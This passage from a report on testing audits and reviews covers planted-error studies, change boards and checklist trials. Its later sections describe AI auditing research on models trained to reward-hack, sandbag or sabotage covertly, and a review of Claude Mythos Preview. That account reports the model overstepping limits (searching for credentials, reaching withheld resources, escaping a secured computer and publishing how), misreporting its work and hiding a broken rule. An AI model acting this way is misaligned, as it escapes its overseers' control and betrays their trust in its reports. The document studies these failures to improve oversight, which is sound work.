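Medical journals have produced much larger samples. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published papers on randomised trials, disguised them, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. They sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, over several months. Two researchers counted how many of the major errors each reviewer reported, without knowing who the reviewer was, and their counts agreed closely.

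In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that 607 reviewers missed most of the major errors planted in three papers. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

Most reviewers still reached the right decision. On the second paper, reviewers without training found an average of 2.13 major errors, and 76% of them recommended rejection. If rejection is final, a reviewer needs to find only one fatal flaw. But if developers can fix the item and resubmit it, as they usually can with software, they will fix the two errors the reviewer found and leave in the other seven.

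A raw count of reported errors can also understate what reviewers are able to see. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, unknowingly took part in another *BMJ* test of this kind. In a letter printed in *Peer review not yet sunk* (2015), Greenhalgh recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look for more. Nobody took up the offer, and the scorers may have counted the unlisted errors as misses.

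Other features of the trial probably pushed the rate up. Reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, and some realized that the errors were deliberate and looked harder. Only about half of the reviewers approached took part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed. All three papers were bad, so the trial couldn't measure how often these reviewers would reject a good one.

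The trial mainly tested whether training helps reviewers. Some attended a full-day workshop and others received a package to study at home. Of the workshop participants who answered the question, 81% expected their reviews to improve. On the next paper, the trained groups found about three major errors, compared with two for the untrained group. Six months later the advantage was no longer clear. Without the planted errors, the journal would have had little evidence of the training's effect beyond the participants' own expectations.

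### Audits of models with planted behaviour

AI researchers use the same idea in auditing games. One team trains a model to have a particular problem, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the aim of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They also trained it not to reveal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

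Auditors did worse in a different game, in which Taylor and colleagues (2025) planted sandbagging, or deliberate failure on tests, in some models. Auditors who could only send the models messages and read their replies could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging. Outside evaluators often have little more access than that, so a clean report from them is weak evidence against sandbagging.

Tests in which human teams look for planted problems are hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer can't take the same test again. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) also called it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. They built AI agents to do the auditing instead, and one agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

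In AuditBench, a much bigger test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in four versions of the same model, using two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to admit it, which made 56 models. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026. It questioned each model at length, then submitted ten guesses, and passed if any was right. It made 16 attempts with each combination of model and auditing tool.

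The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools for inspecting the model's internal workings helped on some models but were less effective overall.

How the researchers planted the behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as the tool did. The easiest models to audit had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against admitting it. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with these models, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from example conversations and had the stronger training. A company that tested its auditors only on the easier models would have overestimated their success rate on the harder ones by more than a factor of two.

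Averages also hide gains and losses on particular behaviours. One tool gave the agent summaries of conversations that another auditing program had run. The agent recognised models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 attempts with the tool, compared with 17 without it. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, the agent's successes fell from 60 to 37, apparently because it relied on the summaries and explored less on its own. Whether a company should adopt such a tool therefore depends on the behaviour in its risk statement.

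AuditBench has no clean models. It also allows ten guesses, which is generous, because an auditor at a real company who reported ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would leave colleagues with a lot of checking. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included clean models when they tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A human auditor working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the result supports the modest claim in the paper's title but is little evidence about whether the audit would catch a model that conceals its intentions.

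Automated reviewers can also invent findings. For *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 150 academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find 180 of them in 60 papers. The model worked through the papers one at a time, in small batches and in a large batch. As the batches grew, it invented errors in the style of the planted ones, including a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the papers, and did not report that it had failed to finish. The audit would have scored well if judged by the number of errors it reported. The model most often missed the plausible errors, which are also the most likely to occur in real papers.

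### How much a small test can prove

If a review's true miss rate is *m*, its chance of finding all 20 of 20 planted problems is (1 − *m*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a miss rate that high at the usual 95% confidence. After a perfect score, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of planted problems, which here gives 15%.

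The same calculation for the tests described above gives sobering results.

| Result | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3 ethics boards turned down the fake study | 86% |
| 3 of 4 teams found the hidden aim | 75% |
| 3 of 3 overt saboteurs found | 63% |
| 7 of 10 planted behaviours found | 61% |
| 20 of 20 found (hypothetical) | 14% |
| 59 of 59 found (hypothetical) | 5% |
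| 299 of 299 found (hypothetical) | 1% |

The perfect score on three saboteurs and the 7 out of 10 are about equally informative. By the same arithmetic, passing both clean models in Anthropic's test is compatible with a false hold rate as high as 78%.

These figures account only for chance, and they assume that the planted problems are a fair and varied sample. Planting the same fault twenty times is closer to running one test than twenty. AuditBench's 16 attempts per model show how consistent the agent is on those 14 behaviours, but even many more attempts would reveal little about how it would do on others.

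Small tests are much better for identifying a bad review than for confirming a good one. If reviewers miss 10 of 20 planted problems, the company can be fairly sure that the true miss rate is above 30% and start fixing the review that week. Comparing two decent reviews takes a larger test. To have an 80% chance of confirming that a new method finds 75% of problems where the old one found 60%, a company would need to plant about 150 problems under each.

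Whether a review catches a planted fault also depends on the fault's size. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) examines JANUS, an automated audit that looks for kinds of questions a language model gets wrong unusually often. In simulations, the model got 40% of ordinary questions wrong and did worse on one planted kind. With two of the audit's three set-ups, the error rate on the planted kind had to be 36 or 37 percentage points higher for JANUS to confirm the pattern in about 80% of simulations. With the third, it had to be 46 or 47 points higher. Such an audit could easily report nothing when a fault raises the error rate from 40% to 55%.

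The same paper also measures false findings without building clean items. It shuffles the model's mistakes at random among the questions, which destroys any real pattern, then reruns the audit. Any pattern the audit still reports must be false.

Few companies could build 59 distinct, realistic faults on their own, let alone 299, so it makes sense to share them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes funding independent checks on the quality of AI audits and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Such a body could keep a secret stock of models with planted faults and give the same ones to every auditor. The results could also serve as evidence of the demonstrated competence that Illinois requires of auditors.

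### Whether two reviewers reach the same decision

A company can learn something about a review without planting problems by having two groups judge the same items separately. This measures the review's reliability, meaning how much the outcome depends on who does the review.

The best-known example comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that selects papers by peer review. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process.

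| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. Because most papers get rejected, two committees deciding at random with the same acceptance rates would have agreed on about 61%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.74 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or about 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted.

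The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 23% of them. As in the earlier experiment, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

In the 2021 experiment, reviewers could also flag papers for ethical problems, which are closer to the concerns of AI review. One set of reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

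Biologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second. If all the flags were right and the two groups worked independently, three shared papers out of 22 would mean that each group found only about 14% of the problem papers, and that there were around 170 in total. This estimate is very rough, because with only three shared papers, one more or less would change it a lot. Some flags were surely mistaken, which would make the reviewers look worse at finding problems than they are. If both groups tended to notice the same obvious cases, they would look better than they are. Even so, whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on who read it.

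When reviewers disagree on a question that has a right answer, at least one of them must be wrong, but agreement proves much less. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees which both accepted papers by counting the references would agree perfectly and choose badly. They also compared reviewers' scores with a crude measure of quality from outside the review, the number of times other researchers had cited each paper after seven years. The scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers but did among rejected ones, which suggests that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

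A company that reviews AI products can test its reviews most cheaply by sending one product in ten to a second group of reviewers who can't see the first group's verdict. Frequent disagreement would show that the review needs clearer criteria before anyone spends money on planting faults. Even if the groups usually agree, both could be missing the same problems.

### Planted faults and real ones

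The most serious objection to all these tests is that planted problems may be easier to find than real ones. Testers can only plant faults they have thought of, so the tests leave out any that nobody has imagined. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models learned the behaviours through narrow, explicit training, which may leave clearer traces than a problem that emerges gradually during ordinary training.

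Evidence from medical journals weakly supports the same conclusion. Reviewers found about 30% of the major errors that Schroter and colleagues had planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the real reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. The kinds of error differ, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

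One answer is to use real flaws. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* used 119 submitted manuscripts. Two experts in systematic reviews judged each one on nine points, such as whether the authors had switched the main outcome of the trial. Junior researchers using a structured checklist tool matched the experts on an average of 6.39 points, compared with 5.03 for the usual peer review. Because the manuscripts contained sound passages as well as faults, the researchers could count false alarms as well as misses. The weakness of this method is that the experts can miss things too, which makes the scores wrong.

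An AI company could similarly put its own past incidents back into review, after removing details that would identify them. These faults would be realistic almost by definition, since someone has already missed them. Reviewers who remember an incident could not take part in its review.

Tests of AI models are also difficult because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic cautions that the model may then behave differently than in real use. An audit could therefore catch planted problems and still miss a real one in a model that behaves better when it detects an evaluation. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly about whether the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. It doubted this partly because the model might have recognised the tests and partly because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour.

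More realistic tests are somewhat harder for models to notice. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built software that imitates the setting in which a model does real research work. When it ran real tasks through the software, models could not reliably distinguish them from the original records, but the scenarios written to test safety were still somewhat recognisable. A company that reports a detection rate for its model audits should therefore also report how often the models appeared to notice the test, and treat the rate as less certain the more often they did.

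## Testing whether a review changes outcomes

A review can find many problems without reducing harm, for instance if a later check would have caught them anyway. An outcome study compares how much harm occurs with and without the review, so its result reflects every step from what the review covers to whether the problems it finds are fixed, along with any deterrence or carelessness the review causes.

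It is hard to measure the effect of a review because nobody can observe how a reviewed launch would have gone without one. Researchers have to compare it with other launches instead. If those launches were safer or riskier to begin with, the comparison mixes the effect of the review with the difference in risk.

### A million changes at financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms in Britain. Its report *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) examined more than a million changes that firms had made to their live computer systems in 2019. The main figures come from 23 firms in retail finance, wholesale finance and insurance. The report counted how many changes led to an incident, meaning that a service was interrupted or its quality dropped.

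Firms label a change "major" if they consider it high-risk or high-impact, and usually send it to a change advisory board, a committee that assesses and authorises changes. Emergency changes, which often repair something already broken, go through a faster version of the process.

| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that led to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | over 1 million | 1.6% |
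| Major changes | nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | over 33,000 | 1.5% |

These rates are approximate, because the FCA reports 13,767 incidents caused by changes in its main text and nearly 20,000 in its annex. The 1.6% rate includes the major changes. Without them, it is about 1.4%.

The changes that got the most scrutiny failed more than twice as often as the others. The boards also approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected nothing all year. The FCA questioned the boards' effectiveness because of the approval figures, but neither those figures nor the higher failure rate shows that the boards were useless.

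The failure rates are confounded by severity. Firms called a change major because they already thought it was dangerous, and people at the FCA's workshops blamed the failures on complexity and on the difficulty of splitting such changes into smaller parts. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on other wards because they are sicker, so their higher death rate is not evidence that intensive care is harmful.

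The major changes caused about 2,600 incidents. If 5.7% of the changes would have failed without the boards (an invented figure), the boards prevented about 1,300 incidents in a year, a third of those that would otherwise have occurred. If 3.8% would have failed without the boards, they prevented none. The FCA's figures would be the same in both cases.

Emergency changes had a faster review and failed slightly less often than other changes, but this doesn't show that a faster review is safer. The FCA suggests that staff may be more careful in an emergency, or that firms may not log a new incident when one is already open for the same fault.

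A high approval rate is also hard to interpret when most changes are harmless. If 5.7% of major changes would have failed, a perfect board would reject those and approve the other 94.3%. A board that approved everything without reading it would have a rate of 100%, so a rate of "over 90%" is consistent with either board. Teams may also prepare more carefully because they have to face the board, and the board may ask for a better plan to reverse a change before approving it, but the approval rate doesn't measure either effect.

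The boards that rejected nothing are more worrying, because they approved every major change that later failed. They may still have helped with timing, and the FCA suggests that many boards act more like "flight control" than a check on quality. A firm could learn more by recording what its board asked teams to change, as well as the final vote.

One FCA finding in favour of oversight is that firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year had a smaller share of changes leading to incidents than firms with newer arrangements. This is weak evidence for the boards, because governance covers much more than a board's approval. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since a firm that has just had a series of failures is likely to overhaul its governance. New arrangements would then be associated with more incidents even if they were better than the old ones. These explanations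 are hard to separate with data from only 23 firms.

Analysts can reduce confounding by comparing changes of similar size on systems of similar age, but this only works for differences that somebody recorded. A change may have gone to the board because an engineer had a bad feeling about it that nobody wrote down. A better solution is to design the comparison so that risk doesn't determine which changes get reviewed.

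### Random assignment

A bank could toss a coin for each major change of moderate risk to decide whether it goes to the board or needs only a colleague's approval. With enough changes, the two groups would be about equally risky, even in ways nobody had recorded, so a clear difference in incidents would be due to the board.

The bank has to count incidents the same way for both groups, preferably using staff who don't know which changes went to the board. Managers also have to accept the coin toss, because moving the most alarming changes back to the board would bring back the confounding.

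Many people would object to skipping a safety review at random, and the law may forbid it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that avoided this problem by comparing two ways of running a review that every participant had to undergo. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator, which requires yearly audits of factories with high pollution potential. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor.

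The trial covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly picked about half of them for a new arrangement, and the rest kept the old system. Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a flat fee. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

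Gujarat's old audit system worked very badly despite safeguards on paper, including limits on how many years an auditor could serve the same factory and the threat of losing certification for false reports. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper set of measurements usually cost.

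Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, because an honest report exposed them to the regulator's harshest penalties.

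A review can reduce harm and still increase the number of problems reported. In the trial by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the new system reported higher pollution than the other auditors did, so a regulator who saw only the audit reports might have thought those factories were dirtier and the trial had failed. The researchers avoided this mistake by measuring pollution in a separate survey of both groups, about six months after the last audits.

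The trial tested all the changes as one package, so it can't show which mattered most. Both groups were audited, so it also can't show what audits achieve compared with no audits. But it is directly relevant to the yearly audits in Illinois, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still be lenient in the hope that the developer will hire them again the next year.

### Staggered introduction

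A company that plans to give every team a new review can still choose at random which teams start first, then compare them with the teams that are waiting. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) used this design to test a required check in surgery. The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the end of the operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity and whether antibiotics have been given. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist in random order, three to four weeks apart. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations and deaths from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the difference in deaths could easily be due to chance.

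The main weakness of this design is that most reviewed items come later than the unreviewed ones, so any general improvement over time can look like an effect of the review unless researchers adjust for the date. Five specialties are also too few for random order to balance the groups well. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the Norwegian sample before the checklist and 55% afterwards. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, date and the patients' health, and the fall in complications remained.

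The study's headline result also leaves out 820 of the 3,083 operations after the checklist's introduction, because staff had skipped all or part of it. Including them shrinks the fall from 8.4 percentage points to 7.5. The difference is small here, but leaving out such cases can badly distort a study's results.

Comparing cases where a review was completed with cases where it was skipped can make the review look more effective than it is. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports that staff at a Dutch hospital fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with patients treated before the hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a complete checklist and 57% higher for patients with none. An unused checklist can't have caused those higher odds. Staff had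 probably skipped it more often when the patient was very ill or the operation was urgent, so the patients with complete checklists were likely to do better anyway.

An AI company that phases in a launch review should therefore count every launch by a team that is supposed to use it, including those that bypassed it. Otherwise the company would measure the review's effect only on teams with enough time and discipline to complete it.

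### Just above and just below a threshold

Many reviews apply only above a certain size or risk score. Items just above the threshold are much like items just below it, except that they get the review. Comparing the two groups' outcomes, which statisticians call a regression discontinuity design, can show the effect of the review without random assignment.

Gujarat requires audits of factories that make certain dyes if they discharge roughly 25,000 litres or more of wastewater a day. Comparing factories that discharge 24,000 litres with those that discharge 26,000 could test the audit requirement itself, which the trial could not do.

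The method needs many items close to the line, and the review must be the only thing that changes there. It also fails if people can choose which side they are on. A factory owner who wants to avoid an audit could report 24,900 litres. Analysts can check whether suspiciously many items sit just below the line. Duflo and colleagues found such a cluster in the old audit reports, where many pollution readings were just under the legal limit.

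The threshold of 10^26 computing operations in the American state laws is poorly suited to such a study. Few models are near it, developers know about it before they start training, and it triggers several duties at once.

A company's own risk score would work better. Suppose products get a score from 0 to 100, and those scoring 60 or more need a full review. The company could compare incidents among products that scored 55 to 59 with those among products that scored 60 to 64. The result would apply to products that score near 60 and might be quite wrong for a product that scored 95.

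### Before and after

The simplest design compares harm before and after a review began. It needs only good records, but it can mislead in several ways.

Companies often introduce a review after an unusually bad period. After Amazon's week of website failures in March 2026, most weeks would probably have been better whatever the company did, so almost any new rule would have looked like a success. A new review can also look like a failure, because companies often start recording incidents more carefully at the same time. An AI product's model and number of users may also change within months.

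Two before-and-after studies of the surgical checklist had very different results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, in eight hospitals from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist.

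Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Urbach and colleagues compared 109,341 procedures in the months before 101 hospitals introduced the checklist with 106,370 afterwards. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the measured fall was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation. But the interval rules out a fall close to the near-halving in the first study.

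One likely reason for the difference is how hospitals introduced the checklist. Each of the eight hospitals in the first study had a local project leader, a full-time data collector and a visit from the main investigators. Ontario required no formal team training. Its hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures. Some staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. If so, the Ontario study measured the effect of requiring a checklist, which can be much smaller than the effect of using one well. AI laws also impose requirements, so the Ontario figure may be the better guide to their effects.

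The early result may also have been too optimistic. People often work more carefully when they know that researchers are watching, and Haynes and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate this from the effect of the checklist. Hospitals are also more likely to publish results that show an improvement. Of the 101 hospitals in Ontario, six had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. About five would have shown a significant change in either direction by chance alone. If only the six with fewer complications had published their results, the checklist would have appeared effective.

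People who had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada disputed the Ontario study in a reply that Longwoods published. They said its method troubled them, and they worried that patients might suffer because of the study. Their criticism of its design has some merit, but the first study was also a before-and-after comparison and had far fewer patients.

A before-and-after study is much stronger if it has a comparison group that never got the review. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes such a study from Scotland, by Ramsay and colleagues (2019). Deaths after surgery fell by 37% in relative terms following the introduction of the checklist, while patients who had no surgery showed no similar trend. This makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider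 safety programme, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the checklist.

Researchers should also choose the main outcome before they see the data. One American study in the review *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* found almost no overall change in wound infections, at 3.1% before the checklist and 3.0% after it. In bowel surgery, infections fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, a statistically significant drop. But the study looked at seven kinds of surgery, and the chance that at least one of them would show a significant change even if the checklist had no effect is about 30%. The bowel result may be real, but it needs a second study. An AI company that tracks a dozen kinds of incident will nearly always find one that improved after a new review, even if the review had no effect.

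### Surveys

The best-known evidence against approval boards comes from a survey by DORA, a research group, now part of Google Cloud, that studies how organisations build and release software. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), DORA asked almost 1,000 people about their organisations' practices and results. Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the "low performer" group. DORA also found no evidence that formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes, and says such review can make failures more likely by encouraging larger, less frequent releases.

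The first of these results is weaker than it looks, because the researchers grouped organisations using four measures, two of which were how often an organisation released software and how quickly a change reached users. Waiting for a board takes time, so organisations with boards would tend to score worse on speed even if the boards prevented many failures.

The result on failures has a different problem, because respondents estimated their own failure rate by choosing a range, and the lowest range was 0–15%. A firm where 1.6% of changes fail and one where 3.8% fail would both have chosen that range, so the survey could not have detected a board cutting failures by more than half at a typical firm in the FCA's sample.

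Everyone answered at a single point in time, so the survey also can't show whether the approvals or the failures came first. DORA observes that organisations often respond to problems by adding approvals. The researchers found respondents through email lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. They say the sample is probably limited to organisations familiar with DevOps, an approach to software that tends to favour lighter approvals.

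The survey is also not evidence for having no review. Forrester's *The New Change Management* argues that it compares central approval with approval inside the team, and DORA recommends that a colleague review every change. The survey's findings are a good reason to run a proper test of an approval board, but a company that abolished its board because of them would be taking a risk.

### How many items a study needs

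Even a perfect design fails if it covers too few items. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

**items per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ is the incident rate without the review and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. Both percentages are conventional, and Haynes and colleagues also used them.

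| Fall in the incident rate | Items needed in each group | Incidents expected in the whole study |
|---|---|---|
| 4% to 2% | about 1,140 | 68 |
| 4% to 3% | about 5,300 | 371 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | about 47,000 | 71 |
| 0.01% to 0.005% | about 471,000 | 71 |

The firms in the FCA's sample made an average of nearly 3,000 major changes each in 2019, and 3.8% of those failed. At those rates, a firm could find out in about nine months whether its board halves the failure rate. If the board prevents only a quarter of failures, the firm would need more than three years or would have to run the trial jointly with other firms.

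Product launches are much rarer. The invented company with 200 launches a year, whose review prevents 39% of serious flaws, would need about 1,590 launches in each group, or sixteen years of launches, to detect that effect. The company would have replaced both the products and the review long before then.

These figures also assume that the items are independent. If a company assigns whole teams to the review, one careless team can produce many incidents in the same group. The required number of items then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of items per team and ρ measures how alike a team's items are. With 50 items per team and a ρ of just 0.02, the factor is about 2, so the 1,140 becomes roughly 2,250. Adding teams helps more than adding items from the same teams.

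### Rare catastrophes

Nobody can test a review against catastrophes in this way, as the last column of the table shows. To detect that a review halves a risk, researchers have to observe about 70 harmful events, however rare those events are. If one frontier model release in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe and a review would halve this risk (both numbers are invented), the study would need 94,000 releases, about 70 of which would lead to catastrophes.

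A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence, both for a review's supporters and for its critics. By the same calculation used for planted problems, twenty releases without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk of up to 14% per release.

Researchers therefore have to measure a proxy, something more common that is connected to the harm, and they need evidence for that connection. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect completion of surgical checklists without a clear fall in deaths, although completion had seemed a sensible proxy for safer surgery. In Gujarat, auditors' reports were a very poor proxy for pollution until other people began checking the measurements. A proxy is more trustworthy if the people who measure it gain nothing from a good result.

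For AI models, the most useful proxies test one step at a time between a review and its outcome. Suppose a review finds that a model gives dangerous help with viruses, and the developer adds a safeguard. Outside testers could try to get the same help from the model with and without the safeguard, without being told which version they have. If 4% of attempts succeed without the safeguard and 2% with it, about 1,140 attempts on each version would probably be enough to show the difference. An automated tester could run that many quickly, although near-identical attempts would provide less evidence than varied ones.

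An experiment like this can show whether a remedy works against the attacks the testers tried. It can also show which of two safeguards is better, or that an expensive one does nothing. It can't show how many people would try to misuse the model, how many of them would build a weapon, or how often a catastrophe would happen with the safeguard in place. Those estimates still depend on expert judgment, and measuring the safeguard's effect very precisely doesn't make them more certain.

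Minor incidents are another common proxy, but they are a reasonable one only when whatever prevents small failures also prevents large ones, and the two often have different causes. In the FCA's data, changes to technology caused 7.4% of customer-facing incidents and 24% of the incidents that firms rated as high severity. A firm that looked only at customer-facing incidents would have badly underestimated how much a better review of its changes could help prevent the worst ones.

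## What frontier model reviews caught and missed

Researchers can't run outcome studies on rare catastrophes, so the evidence on frontier model reviews comes largely from individual cases. These cases can show whether a review failed in coverage, detection, action or remedy, but not how often each kind of failure happens.

Many of the cases below come from Anthropic because it has published detailed accounts of its own failures. A company that disclosed less would appear in fewer of them, even if it were no safer.

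### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026, training results suggested that Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, would be unusually capable. Until then, employees could use a new version as soon as tests during training looked good enough, including in tools such as Claude Code, where the model writes and runs software, sometimes with little supervision. For the first time, Anthropic kept a model out of those tools for 24 hours while staff carried out an alignment review, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

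The stated risk was that a misaligned model might act against Anthropic's interests from inside the company's systems. The review was blocking because only a small testing group had access to the model until research leadership had read the findings and lifted the block. But in its account of the review, Anthropic doesn't name a result that would have kept the block in place, so the public version of the risk statement is incomplete.

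Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They used an automated auditor to test the model in many invented scenarios, then ran it again while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Other checks tested how well the model could evade safeguards, how much it could reason without writing anything down, and whether it deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities. Staff also replayed a week of real requests from employees to coding agents and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get it to steal the company's most important cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

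The model refused to engage with either theft, even under pressure. In one test it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

The review also had unfavorable findings. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor detecting it, and it could do more reasoning without leaving a written trace. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, or submitted proofs it knew were wrong. Leadership still followed the recommendation to lift the block, and internal use began on February 24.

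The most concerning behaviour came to light only after that. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped every similar evaluation in the company, despite warnings to be careful. It posted an employee's internal code on a public page against that person's wishes. Several times it searched for credentials and got into resources that Anthropic had withheld from it. In a separate test, it was asked to break out of a secured computer. It succeeded, then published details of its method on public websites without being asked. In rare cases it broke a rule and tried to hide that it had.

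Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved versions before the final model. The company changed the training several times in response and considers the final model greatly improved, though not completely free of the problem.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the miss. The automated auditor cannot easily imitate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are rare. A small testing group used the model in fewer ways than the whole company later did, but admitting more people would have defeated the purpose of holding the model back. The 24-hour limit also encouraged the team to focus on the most blatant failures. The team concluded that it should have rehearsed its tests on an even earlier version.

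The tests were probably also a poor match for the risk. Several checks tested whether the model had aims of its own, and Anthropic still believes that Mythos Preview had none. The later incidents seem to have come from a model trying too hard to finish an assigned task. Such a model can also damage a company's systems, but a test that gives it a chance to steal its own weights is unlikely to reveal the problem.

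Anthropic judged the review worthwhile and decided to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools that employees actually use. That is reasonable for a one-day check if it would catch a model inclined to steal its weights, but one model passing is little evidence that it would. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) acknowledges that the company's full alignment audit, which takes longer than the 24-hour review, missed the most recent model that staff had trained to misbehave as a test.

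It is harder to find out what happened next, because Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September have no section on a review before internal use like the one for Mythos Preview. They do describe some of the promised steps to make testing more realistic. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran audits on isolated computers with copies of Anthropic's own code, and the model apparently had difficulty distinguishing these audits from real use. All three cards also cover monitoring after internal use begins. In the July card, Anthropic reports that this monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses.

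### How many tests it takes to see a rare behaviour

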